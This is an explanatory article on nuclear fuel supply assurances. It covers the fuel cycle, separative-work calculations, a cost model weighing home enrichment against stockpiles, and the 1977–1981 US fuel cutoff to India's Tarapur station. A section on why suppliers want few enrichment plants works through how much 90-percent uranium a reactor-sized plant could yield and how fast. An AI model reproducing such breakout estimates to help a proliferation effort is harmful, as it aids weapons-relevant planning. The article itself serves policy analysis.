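# Nuclear fuel supply assurances and why recipient states distrusted them

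## How reactor fuel is made and what a supply assurance promises

A nuclear fuel supply assurance is a promise that a state which runs nuclear reactors but does not enrich uranium will continue to receive fuel for them. The supplier state, whose government controls the export, usually makes this promise to the recipient state. It guards against a cutoff, meaning a stop or long delay in supply for political or legal reasons rather than because of an unpaid bill or technical fault. Since the 1970s, governments, companies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, have offered such promises in many forms. Several states still kept or built their own enrichment plants.

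Such promises are hard to draft because fuel passes through several companies and countries before it reaches a reactor, and because one of the steps in making it is also a step towards a bomb.

### From ore to fuel assembly

Mining is the first of four industrial steps. Companies dig up uranium ore or, more often today, dissolve the uranium underground and pump it out. A mill then produces yellowcake, an oxide powder that is more than 80 percent uranium, according to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, but Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia supply about two thirds of it, as Claire Maden notes in her introduction to the fuel trade, *A guide*.

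Next, a chemical plant converts yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperature. Only Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States have commercial conversion plants.

Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split and release the reactor's heat. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, and most reactors need 3 to 5 percent. The gas goes into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward and leaves the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands together. The product is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) if it contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it contains 20 percent or more. Russia's Rosatom, the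 British-Dutch-German company Urenco and France's Orano dominate exports. Rosatom alone had about 44 percent of world capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

In the last step, fabrication, a plant converts the enriched gas back to an oxide, bakes it into ceramic pellets about a centimetre across, stacks the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. The operator replaces 25 to 30 percent of the fuel in the reactor about once a year.

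A supplier can stop delivery at any of these steps. Most buyers sign separate contracts for uranium, conversion, enrichment and fabrication, so there are four markets (Kidd 2010). In Maden's example, uranium mined in Australia is converted in Canada, enriched in Britain and fabricated into fuel in Sweden for a reactor in South Africa. Exports along such a route need government approval. A government may also keep a right of prior consent over material it supplied, which means that others need its approval for what they do with the material after export.

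How badly a stop hurts depends on where it falls. Up to and including enrichment the material is interchangeable, and a buyer can replace one seller's with another's if anyone is willing to sell. Assemblies are different, because each fits a particular reactor design and most of the main fabricators are the firms that built the reactors, or subsidiaries of those firms. Yuri Yudin drew the consequence in a 2009 book for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*: guaranteed LEU does not help a recipient state straight away, because what it loads into the reactor is finished assemblies. Yet nearly all supply assurances concern enrichment. Fabricating ordinary uranium fuel brings a state no closer to a weapon, so a worried recipient can build a fabrication plant without alarming anyone. It cannot do that with enrichment. (A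 minority of reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, burn natural uranium and avoid the problem.)

### Measuring enrichment

Plant capacity and enrichment contracts are stated in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of separating uranium into a product richer in uranium-235 and a poorer waste stream called tails. The number of SWU depends on the quantities of uranium and their uranium-235 concentrations, not on the type of machine used.

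Take 1 kg of LEU at 4.5 percent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with 0.25 percent left in the tails. Neither uranium nor uranium-235 disappears, so the feed F, product P and tails T must satisfy two equations, in which x stands for the concentration of uranium-235:

F = P + T

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + T·x(T)

Solving them for the feed gives

F/P = (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 9.2

The kilogram of LEU therefore takes 9.2 kg of natural uranium and leaves 8.2 kg of tails. For the work, engineers give each stream a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)], with x as a fraction, and subtract the value of what went in from the value of what came out:

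SWU = P·V(x(P)) + T·V(x(T)) − F·V(x(F))

SWU ≈ 2.78 + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) ≈ 6.9

A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of LEU a year, which takes about 137,000 SWU to produce. Platov (2025) estimates 120,000 SWU for fuel enriched to 3.75 percent, and the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), estimates 146,000 for fuel enriched to 5 percent. Holdren estimates that about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges could do that much work.

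Because the tails concentration can be adjusted, a buyer short of uranium can make up part of the shortfall with extra enrichment, and one short of enrichment can use more uranium, though neither can fully replace the other. The World Nuclear Association calculates that 1 kg of LEU at 5 percent takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of uranium with tails at 0.25 percent, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg with tails at 0.20 percent.

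### Why suppliers want few enrichment plants

The same formula works for weapons uranium, usually taken as 90 percent or more.

| | LEU at 4.5 percent | HEU at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium per kg of product | 9.2 kg | 195 kg |
| SWU per kg of product | 6.9 | 208 |
| Quantity | 20,000 kg, one reactor for a year | 25 kg, one batch |
| Total SWU | 137,000 | 5,200 |

An enrichment plant just large enough to supply one power reactor could produce enough uranium enriched to 90 percent each year for about 26 batches of 25 kg. The 25 kg is a round number, not a threshold. Holdren assumes that much for an implosion weapon and twice as much for the simpler gun type. As Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the IAEA's inspection yardstick is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or nearly 28 kg of metal at 90 percent, and is not the minimum for a bomb. By that measure,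 the plant could produce about 24 batches a year.

Most of the enrichment work comes early, while there is still a lot of uranium-238 to remove. Making 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent takes about 21 kg of LEU at 4.5 percent, and enriching that LEU already took 145 of the 208 SWU, or 70 percent. With a stock of reactor-grade LEU, the plant in the example would need only about four days' capacity to make a 25 kg batch. This estimate leaves out the time to rearrange the machines and build the weapon, but Cole Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*, a study of fuel assurances, describes the changes such a plant would need as relatively small.

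An enrichment plant can also be too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to supply a weapons program. Holdren puts Iran's enrichment capacity before the American strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000 SWU a year. Even 60,000 would have been enough for about six gun-type weapons a year.

International law does not forbid such plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may hold nuclear weapons. Every other party has promised not to acquire them and accepts comprehensive safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in the state. Many of these parties also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and the IAEA inspects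 only specified facilities and materials there. The treaty also affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy, though governments dispute whether that right extends to enrichment.

Safeguards let inspectors detect a diversion of uranium but do not physically prevent one. A state can also lawfully build an enrichment plant under full inspection, then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep the plant. Supplier states have therefore wanted few enrichment plants in the world, however well inspected, and they offer other states supply assurances in return for not building their own.

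### The forms an assurance can take

- A contract. Most uranium changes hands under agreements of 3 to 15 years, and enrichers also sell on long terms. A contract binds the companies that sign it, and a government can still refuse the export licence.

- A government undertaking. The supplier state itself promises to let the fuel leave, often in the cooperation agreement that governs its nuclear trade with the recipient. Britain went further with its "enrichment bond", which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 2011: the supplier government commits itself in advance to grant export approval if the IAEA certifies that the recipient meets set conditions.

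- A second supplier. The recipient buys from two countries, or the suppliers agree to stand in for one another. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) proposed that if politics stopped one enricher, the others should supply the missing amount in equal shares.

- A share in a plant. The recipient pays part of the cost of an enrichment plant abroad and takes part of the output, normally without access to the technology. Eurodif, in France, had owners from five countries.

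- A swap. The recipient hands over nuclear material that it already holds and gets reactor fuel in exchange.

- A reserve. Someone sets aside a stock of LEU, often called a fuel bank, for states whose normal supply has failed for political reasons. The IAEA has one in Kazakhstan. A reserve can also be "virtual", a set of pledges by suppliers to release material when asked.

These forms can be combined. The World Nuclear Association's scheme relies first on the ordinary market, then on enrichers backing each other up, and on government stocks as a last resort. The IAEA has also treated any assurance mechanism purely as a backup to the market.

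Whoever drafts a reserve must also decide what to store. An expert group that the IAEA convened under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of its inspectorate, compared the options in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). UF6 keeps for long periods and can become fuel for many kinds of reactor, but it is also the easiest form to enrich further. Oxide powder degrades sooner. Pellets are stable, but their design varies with the reactor type, and finished assemblies fit only the reactor core they were made for. A stock that suits many buyers therefore needs more processing before any of them can use it as fuel. The group also saw a weakness in virtual reserves, because the material would stay in the countries that worried buyers trusted least.

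### Five questions to ask of any assurance

Anyone who drafts or relies on one of these promises needs to know who can stop delivery, on what grounds, who decides whether a case meets those grounds, how long the buyer can manage without delivery, and what the buyer gives up that it cannot get back. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* compared the proposals of the 2000s using a similar list of six questions, and found that states disagreed most about the conditions for access and who judges whether they are met. Those six questions describe the offer, while the last two questions here concern the buyer's position, which can be strong or weak under the same offer.

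Governments as well as companies can stop delivery, including governments that hold prior consent rights over material now in another country. The expert group therefore expected buyers to ask for uranium free of "national flags", with no such rights attached.

A supplier's grounds for refusal can be narrow or open-ended. The expert group wanted decisions on prior consent to depend mainly on non-proliferation, especially whether the recipient complies with safeguards. It accepted that a supplier might also cite poor safety, weak physical security or insolvency, and each added ground makes it easier for a reluctant government to refuse. The group also acknowledged that a state might cut off supplies simply to gain leverage.

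If the supplier decides whether its own grounds for refusing are valid, the recipient has little more than the supplier's goodwill. The enrichment bond gives that decision to the IAEA. Harvey points out that no court could punish a supplier that still broke the bond. Its reputation would suffer, since everyone could see that the refusal was political, but how well this protects the recipient depends on how much the supplier cares about its reputation.

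How long a state can withstand a supply cutoff depends mostly on its stocks. A newly refuelled reactor can run for about a year, and 20 tonnes of LEU fit into some 13 standard transport cylinders, so a utility can store several years' supply if it can obtain it, though it still needs a fabricator to turn the LEU into fuel. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, stated in 2011 that no supply disruption had ever reduced the industry's electricity output. That claim leaves out any case in which a government kept its reactors running by paying more or making concessions on other matters. The record may also owe as much to utilities' stocks as to suppliers' reliability.

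A buyer's concessions are often harder to reverse than the supplier's promise. The buyer cannot easily recover money it has invested in a foreign plant or uranium it handed over first in a swap, and if it disbands its centrifuge engineers, it needs years to train new ones. The supplier may be able to withdraw its promise with a vote. The expert group noted that a state that has promised access only in its own legislation, without a binding international agreement, is free to repeal that legislation.

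## Comparing the cost of a cutoff with the cost of enriching at home

A recipient state that doubts a supply assurance can insure itself by building its own enrichment plant. The price of that insurance is the extra money home enrichment costs each year:

extra yearly cost = (home cost per SWU − market price per SWU) × SWU needed

In return the state avoids the loss from a cutoff, averaged over the many years in which none happens:

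expected yearly loss = p × days of lost output not covered by stocks × cost of a lost day

The probability that a cutoff begins in a given year is p. At the break-even value of p, the expected cost of a cutoff equals the extra cost of enriching uranium at home. A state that thinks a cutoff is more likely than that can expect to save money by enriching at home; otherwise it does better to keep buying.

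### The price of an SWU, bought or made

The price of enrichment depends on when the buyer signed its contract. American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, all of it under long-term contracts, according to the US Energy Information Administration's survey, the *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). The spot price, for one-off purchases, was about $200 at the end of June 2026, according to Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026). Many of the older contracts were signed before Western buyers began to turn away from Russia. A state choosing now would probably pay closer to $200, so the calculation uses that price first and then the lower one.

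The cost of enriching at home is much less certain, but Urenco's accounts allow a rough estimate for an experienced company. Its costs in 2025, before depreciation, interest and tax, were about €1.3 billion, going by its *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026). Its *Annual report and accounts 2025* puts its capacity at 17.2 million SWU a year, which makes the cost about €75, or nearly $90, per SWU. That is probably a little high for enrichment alone, because Urenco also has other businesses.

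Capital costs come on top of running costs. Urenco spent €616 million on capital projects in 2025 and plans to add 4.6 million SWU of yearly capacity by 2036. Ten years of spending at the 2025 rate would come to around $1,500 for each SWU of new yearly capacity. The true figure could be well above or below this, because some of the money goes to refurbishing old plants and spending may rise. With 8 percent interest and repayment over 20 years, $1,500 of capital costs about $150 a year. Adding running costs brings the total to $240 per SWU.

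A small plant costs more per SWU than a large one. Doubling the output takes roughly twice as many centrifuges, but developing a reliable centrifuge, setting up a factory to make it, and licensing and guarding the site cost almost the same whatever the plant's size. Engineers often assume that a plant's total cost grows with its capacity to the power of about 0.7, so a plant one tenth the size costs about twice as much per SWU. It is uncertain how large a centrifuge plant must be before unit costs stop falling much, a size economists call the minimum efficient scale. But Urenco is adding a block of 750,000 SWU to an existing Dutch plant, enough for five reactors, while a state with one reactor needs 137,000 SWU.

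The calculation therefore uses $240 per SWU for a state with ten reactors and $480 for a state with one. Both figures understate the cost for a newcomer, which would have to develop the expertise Urenco already has.

### How quickly a cutoff hurts

A 1,000-megawatt gas plant burns more than a billion cubic metres of gas a year and depends on a steady flow from a pipeline or storage, while a reactor needs refuelling only every 12 to 24 months.

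Material already in the supply chain gives the buyer more time. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, Neff and Jacoby (1979) found that the uranium for a reload took more than twenty months to become finished fuel assemblies. A stop in uranium deliveries would therefore not reduce electricity output for nearly two years. They estimated that, with the stocks held at the time, most major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years without new uranium and for several years without new enrichment. They called this a "flywheel effect", which was weaker for countries with small programmes.

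American utilities still hold uranium stocks that could cushion a cutoff. According to EIA, they owned 118 million pounds at the end of 2025, nearly three years' worth at that year's rate of 40.9 million pounds loaded into reactors. Some of it was at processing plants abroad, where a foreign government could delay its delivery.

Suppose a cutoff lasts three years and the buyer has fuel for one, so it loses 730 days of output. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces an average of 21,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If replacement electricity costs $100 per MWh and the idle reactor saves $10 per MWh in fuel, each lost day costs about $1.9 million. The $100 and $10 figures are assumptions, and a buyer can substitute its own.

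| | One reactor | Ten reactors |
|---|---|---|
| SWU needed per year | 137,000 | 1.37 million |
| Home cost per SWU | $480 | $240 |
| Extra yearly cost, market price $200 | $38 million | $55 million |
| Loss from one three-year cutoff | $1.4 billion | $14 billion |
| Break-even probability, market price $200 | 2.7 percent a year | 0.4 percent a year |
| Break-even probability, market price $109 | 3.6 percent a year | 1.3 percent a year |

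The state with one reactor should build an enrichment plant only if it expects a three-year cutoff more often than about once in 37 years. For the state with ten reactors, the threshold is once in 260 years, but that figure could easily change because it depends on a $40 difference between two uncertain prices. If the large plant's cost were $400 per SWU, the break-even probability would rise to 1.9 percent a year, or roughly once in 50 years. If the cost were below $200, the plant would pay for itself without any cutoff.

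The length of the cutoff matters as much as its likelihood. If it lasted 18 months instead of three years, the buyer would lose only six months of output, and the break-even probabilities would be about 11 percent and 1.5 percent. A buyer with three years of fuel in storage would lose no output in either case.

Enrichment is also a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so a government can afford an uneconomic plant. Nuclear News' *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report* (2026) gives a spot price of $86.36 a pound for uranium at the end of July 2026. At that price, the uranium for a year's fuel costs about $41 million, and enriching it costs $27 million at $200 per SWU. Together they cost just under $9 per MWh. If nuclear electricity costs $80 per MWh, that is 11 percent of the total, and enrichment alone is about 4 percent. The home plant would raise the cost of electricity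 by 6 percent for the state with one reactor and by less than 1 percent for the state with ten.

### How often supply has failed

Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management* (2009) that no state with comprehensive safeguards had ever had to shut down a nuclear power plant because a supplier denied it fuel. He regarded the ordinary market as the main assurance, since several enrichers compete and a utility can spread its contracts among them. Few buyers had shown interest in multinational enrichment plants, which he took as a sign that the market already served them well. The International Peace Institute likewise judged in 2010 that political denials of fuel were rare. Urenco, an enrichment supplier, reports that it met every delivery in 2025 to more than 50 customers in over 20 countries,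 though this is the company's own account of a single year.

The absence of forced shutdowns gives a rough upper limit on the yearly risk of one. Of the thirty countries that the institute counted with power reactors, about seventeen had no nuclear weapons, no enrichment of their own and no reliance on natural-uranium reactors. Over thirty years, that makes about 500 state-years without a forced shutdown. When an event has never happened in n trials, statisticians commonly take 3/n as the highest probability that still fits the record, which here is 0.6 percent a year. That is well below the break-even probability for one reactor, so an average buyer with a small programme has no financial case for an enrichment plant. For a state with ten reactors, the break-even probability may be as low as 0.4 percent, and the record is too short to rule out a financial case.

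Shutdowns are a narrow measure, however, because supply sometimes failed while the reactors kept running. Neff and Jacoby describe how in 1977 Canada withheld uranium it had contracted to sell to Japan and others, and how Australia stayed out of the market from 1972 to 1976. Goldschmidt himself recalls a uranium cartel in the mid-1970s, and a time when the West's only supplier of enrichment refused new orders or imposed harsh terms.

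The average is also a poor guide for a politically isolated buyer. Goldschmidt's example was Belgium, which then got 55 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and protected itself with many suppliers, contracts of different lengths and stocks in several places. He accepted that Belgium might face a smaller risk of a political cutoff than some other countries. Suppose that one of the seventeen states faced a 5 percent chance of a forced shutdown every year and the others faced none. There would still be a 21 percent chance of thirty years without a shutdown (0.95 to the power of 30 is 0.21). If the seventeenth buyer took reassurance from that record, as the other sixteen rightly could, it would overlook a risk high enough to justify the cost of an enrichment plant serving even one reactor.

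Such a buyer also gains less from competition among sellers. A second enricher protects it against a dispute with one government, but not against sanctions that all the sellers' governments impose together.

### A stockpile instead of a plant

A state can also insure itself by buying fuel early and storing it. Two extra years of LEU for one reactor, enough to cover the rest of the three-year cutoff, cost about $137 million at mid-2026 spot prices, before conversion and fabrication. Uranium doesn't spoil, and the owner can use or sell it later, so the yearly cost is mainly interest, about $11 million at 8 percent, compared with $38 million for the plant. The stockpile breaks even at a cutoff probability of 0.8 percent.

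The state with one reactor could hold seven additional years of LEU for the extra $38 million a year that its own plant would cost. A small buyer worried about a cutoff should therefore stockpile LEU before it considers centrifuges, as long as suppliers will sell it more than it immediately needs. Goldschmidt also advised a utility with a single reactor to keep a proportionally larger reserve of finished assemblies on site, because it can hardly divide its purchases among several suppliers. Neighbouring states with new programmes could also form a joint fuel-buying company large enough to use several suppliers.

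With ten reactors the comparison is closer. Two extra years of LEU would cost $110 million a year in interest, twice the plant's extra cost of $55 million. But the plant needs uranium to enrich, and the same governments might cut that off too. Kazakhstan, Canada, Namibia, Uzbekistan and Australia mined 90 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, according to the *Quarterly Operating Update* (2026) of Yellow Cake, a company that buys and holds uranium for investors. Storing two years of natural uranium to keep the plant running would add $66 million a year in interest, raising the plant's extra cost to $121 million, slightly more than the cost of the LEU stockpile. The plant would still depend on someone to convert the uranium to UF6.

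Even large countries that enrich uranium at home depend on imported uranium. American plants supplied 23 percent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2025, but American mines supplied only 7 percent of the uranium delivered to them, EIA found. Canada and Kazakhstan were the largest sources of uranium for utilities in both the United States and Europe, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. A home enrichment plant fully protects a state from a cutoff only if the state also has its own ore, or ore suppliers who would not join the cutoff.

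A stockpile eventually runs out, while an enrichment plant can keep running as long as it has uranium, so the plant is better protection against a cutoff that lasts ten years or has no known end. A stockpile held abroad may also be out of reach in an emergency. Yellow Cake keeps all its uranium at sites in Canada and France, which suits an investor, but a utility that stored its emergency fuel there would need an export licence to get it out. A stockpile held at home avoids that problem, and supplier states have less reason to object to it because the owner cannot turn it into weapons uranium without an enrichment plant.

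A stockpile is also quicker to obtain than enrichment capacity. The American company Centrus began making centrifuges for an expansion in December 2025 and expects the first new capacity in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*. Centrus already had a design and a site, so a state starting from nothing would wait longer, and it would need stocks in the meantime.

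### Costs outside the sum

The calculation uses a replacement cost of $100 for each lost megawatt-hour, but if ten reactors stop together, there may not be enough spare power at any price. If the loss is $1,000 per megawatt-hour instead, the break-even probabilities fall to 0.27 percent for one reactor and 0.04 percent for ten. A government may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as a household does when it insures its home.

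The sum also leaves out the higher prices and political concessions that a buyer may accept to prevent a cutoff. A plant would strengthen the buyer's bargaining position, even if it never covered all the country's needs. Governments also have reasons to enrich that are unrelated to electricity, such as prestige and the option of building weapons.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that building an enrichment plant does not change p, which is often wrong. Suppliers can respond to a plant by withholding uranium, reactors or fabrication services that they would otherwise have sold, so a state that other governments already suspect may bring on the cutoff it wanted to insure against. The plant can also become a military target, as Iran's plants did in 2025.

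## Writing a contract that a later law can override, as at India's Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium that a planned power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, would need for thirty years. The last American shipment arrived between September 1980 and April 1981, more than twelve years before the promise was due to end. Neither government had cancelled the agreement, but in 1978 Congress had passed a law that tied each shipment to a condition India had never accepted. Deliveries were delayed, then only partly filled, and eventually stopped.

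American officials cleared fuel for Tarapur in 1978, 1979 and 1980, though later accounts often describe supply as ending all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* dates the halt in American nuclear exports to a few years after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Indian analyst Brahma Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, puts the cutoff in the mid-1970s, and others give 1978, the year of the law.

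### The terms of 1963 and 1966

The agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), came into force on 25 October 1963. It covered one station, with two American-built reactors and a combined output of about 380 megawatts. These were its main terms on fuel:

- The United States would sell, and India would buy, all the enriched uranium Tarapur required, up to a net total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235.

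- India would run the station only on American enriched uranium and on material produced from it, such as plutonium.

- India could not hold more of the uranium than a full reactor load, plus whatever both governments thought necessary for efficient and continuous operation.

- India would accept safeguards on the station and its fuel, and would not use either for weapons or any other military purpose. It could reprocess the spent fuel at home once both governments had determined that safeguards would work there.

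- If India broke these guarantees and did not put matters right within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement.

Tarapur imported 17 to 21 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. Producing that much at 2.7 percent enrichment takes roughly 55,000 to 68,000 separative work units (SWU), at most half of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs annually. A buyer that small would normally protect itself with a stockpile or a second supplier, but India had given up the right to use a second supplier and had given the United States a say in how large the stockpile could be.

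The agreement's grounds for suspension were narrow and did not include a refusal to let inspectors into India's other nuclear plants. The agreement predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never joined. It made exports of reactor parts subject to American laws and licence requirements but contained no such provision for fuel. It left the terms and delivery schedules for fuel to a separate contract. It named no court or arbitrator.

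That contract, dated 17 May 1966, was much less favourable to India. Article XI required India to comply with American law on the ownership and supply of enriched uranium, including later changes in law or policy. A 1971 amendment made India responsible for obtaining all the necessary licences. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford relied on these clauses in an opinion of March 1979. Both were members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses American nuclear exports. Their opinion accompanies Bickwit (1980), *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a memorandum by the commission's general counsel. Although India held a thirty-year promise in the other document, it had accepted in this contract that the seller could change the rules.

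### How the 1978 Act worked

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur fuel. In U.S. Senate hearings published as *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), Senator John Glenn recalled that the United States had told India in writing, four years before the test, not to use American materials in nuclear explosives. Glenn, the main Senate sponsor of the law that followed, called the test a prime motivation for it.

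The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act*, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of U.S. nuclear exports to every state except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. India had several plants that inspectors could not enter. The House committee that handled the bill named India and South Africa as the countries it would affect most, though the Act also made supply to Europe, Japan and Brazil less certain.

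A shipment now had to pass up to four stages:

1. The State Department tells the NRC that the executive branch does not consider the export harmful to American defence and security.

2. The NRC decides whether the export meets the legal criteria. These include safeguards on the exported material, a ban on explosive use, physical protection, and American prior consent to reprocessing or transfer to another country. After a grace period they also include comprehensive safeguards. If the export meets them all, the NRC must grant the licence.

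3. If the NRC cannot make that finding, it publishes its reasons and sends the application to the President. The President may authorise the export by executive order, on finding that refusal would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger security.

4. Congress then has sixty days of session in which to block the order. That takes a majority in both chambers, and the President cannot veto the result. (The Supreme Court struck down congressional vetoes of this kind in 1983.)

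After a grace period, the law required comprehensive safeguards for any export application filed after 10 September 1979, and for an earlier application if its first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. Joseph Nye, then the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, had objected to a fixed date while the bill was before Congress, calling it an "18-month guillotine".

The Act preserved the authority to continue cooperation under existing agreements and required the President to renegotiate them. But its new export criteria applied to every shipment, including those under older agreements, so Congress could leave the 1963 agreement in force and still stop the fuel. The Act also barred exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tested a nuclear device after it took effect. The legal obstacle for India was therefore its unsafeguarded plants, not its 1974 explosion.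 In the same Act, Congress declared that the United States would be a reliable supplier to nations with effective non-proliferation policies and promised them an international fuel stock.

### Four consignments

| Consignment | Due | NRC decision | Cleared by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 tonnes | September 1977 | Split 2 to 2 | Carter, April 1978 | Went ahead |
| 16.8 tonnes | April to October 1978 | Licensed | NRC, March 1979 | Went ahead |
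| 19.9 tonnes | 1979 | Refused | Carter, June 1980 | Arrived after September 1980 |
| 19.9 tonnes | 1980 | Refused | Carter, June 1980 | Never arrived |

The first consignment was already half a year late when the Act passed. Prime Minister Morarji Desai described its progress to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, in a debate recorded as *Reported Decision of United States to Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978). American officials had held the fuel back while Congress debated the bill. Carter told the Indian parliament in January 1978 that it would come, and the executive branch recommended a licence later that month. In February three American environmental groups asked the NRC to reopen public hearings. The commission met twice in March but could not decide because two members were absent.

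The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finally voted on 20 April and split evenly. A week later, Carter authorised the export of 7,638 kg of fuel in an order titled *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. He argued that Congress had allowed the grace period for negotiation, and that refusing fuel would ruin the chance of persuading India to accept comprehensive safeguards. In July the House rejected a motion to overturn the order by 227 votes to 181, and the Senate did not vote.

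The second consignment needed no order from the President, because three of the five commissioners found that it met the criteria. Gilinsky and Bradford disagreed. India had always linked its own obligations under the 1963 agreement to continued American supply. They reasoned that if the law cut off supply in a year, India might consider itself free of safeguards on all the American fuel it already held, so its current assurances were not good enough.

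The last two applications, for 19,858.8 kg each, came up for decision after the second deadline had passed. (Carter dated the earlier one to September 1978, but the NRC's order gives November 1977, when India applied for the previous consignment.) The State Department argued that the safeguards condition still did not apply, since India had filed both applications before September 1979 and had reasonably planned on shipment before March 1980. Bickwit considered that reading indefensible. An application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa had been pending since 1975, and under it the government could approve that export years later without comprehensive safeguards.

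The commissioners agreed with their lawyer. On 16 May 1980, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), they found that neither application met the criteria. They refused both by a vote of 4 to 0. The fifth member, Richard Kennedy, missed the meeting but would have voted the same way. The commissioners added that they were not recommending for or against the export.

Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), warned him in *Daily Report* that the House would very likely reject the two shipments if he submitted them together. Carter wrote in the margin that he too was concerned about "the wisdom of the earlier decision", but on 19 June, in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) authorised the export of 39,718 kg. He argued that supplying the fuel would keep American controls on the fuel already in India and leave India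 no grounds to claim that the United States had broken the agreement. He also wanted better relations with India after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He maintained that both applications fell within the grace period, so no other country could treat his order as a precedent.

The House voted 298 to 98 against the shipments on 18 September. Six days later the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from his aircraft, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

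Even this did not secure both shipments. Narasimha Rao, India's external affairs minister, told parliament in April 1981 that the 1979 consignment had come and the 1980 one had not. His statement is in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). The administration had promised Congress that any later fuel would have to meet the full conditions of the Act, and an application that India filed in September 1980 was still waiting for an answer. (Rao also told members that the new safeguards condition applied from September 1980, a year later than the first deadline in the Act.)

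If the first two consignments arrived in full, India received about 44 of the 64 tonnes due between September 1977 and the end of 1980. Deliveries also came at unpredictable times, with delays that one member of parliament put at between 20 and 104 weeks.

The effect on electricity is harder to establish. Desai told parliament in March 1978 that the delay had forced Tarapur to reduce its output and had disrupted the fuel factory at Hyderabad. If he was right, the World Nuclear Association's claim that no supply disruption has reduced the industry's output is wrong. But the station never ran out of fuel, and Gilinsky estimated in May 1980 that India had enough to last until early 1983. Both accounts can be true, because an operator that does not know when the next delivery will come has good reason to reduce output. A member of the upper house said in 1982 that Tarapur was working at 40 to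 50 percent of capacity, but he did not separate the effect of fuel shortages from that of technical faults.

Kennedy warned that the handling of the Tarapur export could drive buyers in other countries to different suppliers or to build their own fuel plants. They had watched the State Department recommend the export, another federal agency refuse it, and the President reverse the refusal, subject to review by Congress. He did not see how they could tell which part of the government to believe.

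### Could a law of 1978 change a bargain of 1963?

India's argument hardly changed in four years. Rao gave it most plainly in October 1982, in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of questions in the upper house. He said that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963, so no American legislation could interfere with the fuel until 1993. A year earlier, he had told the lower house that the agreement had the force of a treaty. India had also kept to the agreement, as American officials accepted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export License Application Analysis* for one Tarapur shipment.

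The American side argued that India had changed the bargain first. India had exploded a device made with the help of peaceful nuclear imports, and it went on running plants that nobody could inspect. Senator Abraham Ribicoff told the Senate hearings that Washington had already made two concessions, by not protesting India's use of American heavy water and by continuing to ship fuel in 1979, and had got nothing for either. If India escaped the new condition, other countries would ask for the same exemption. Gilinsky and Bradford added that India had agreed in the 1966 contract to comply with changes in American law, so the United States owed it no fuel until it met the new condition.

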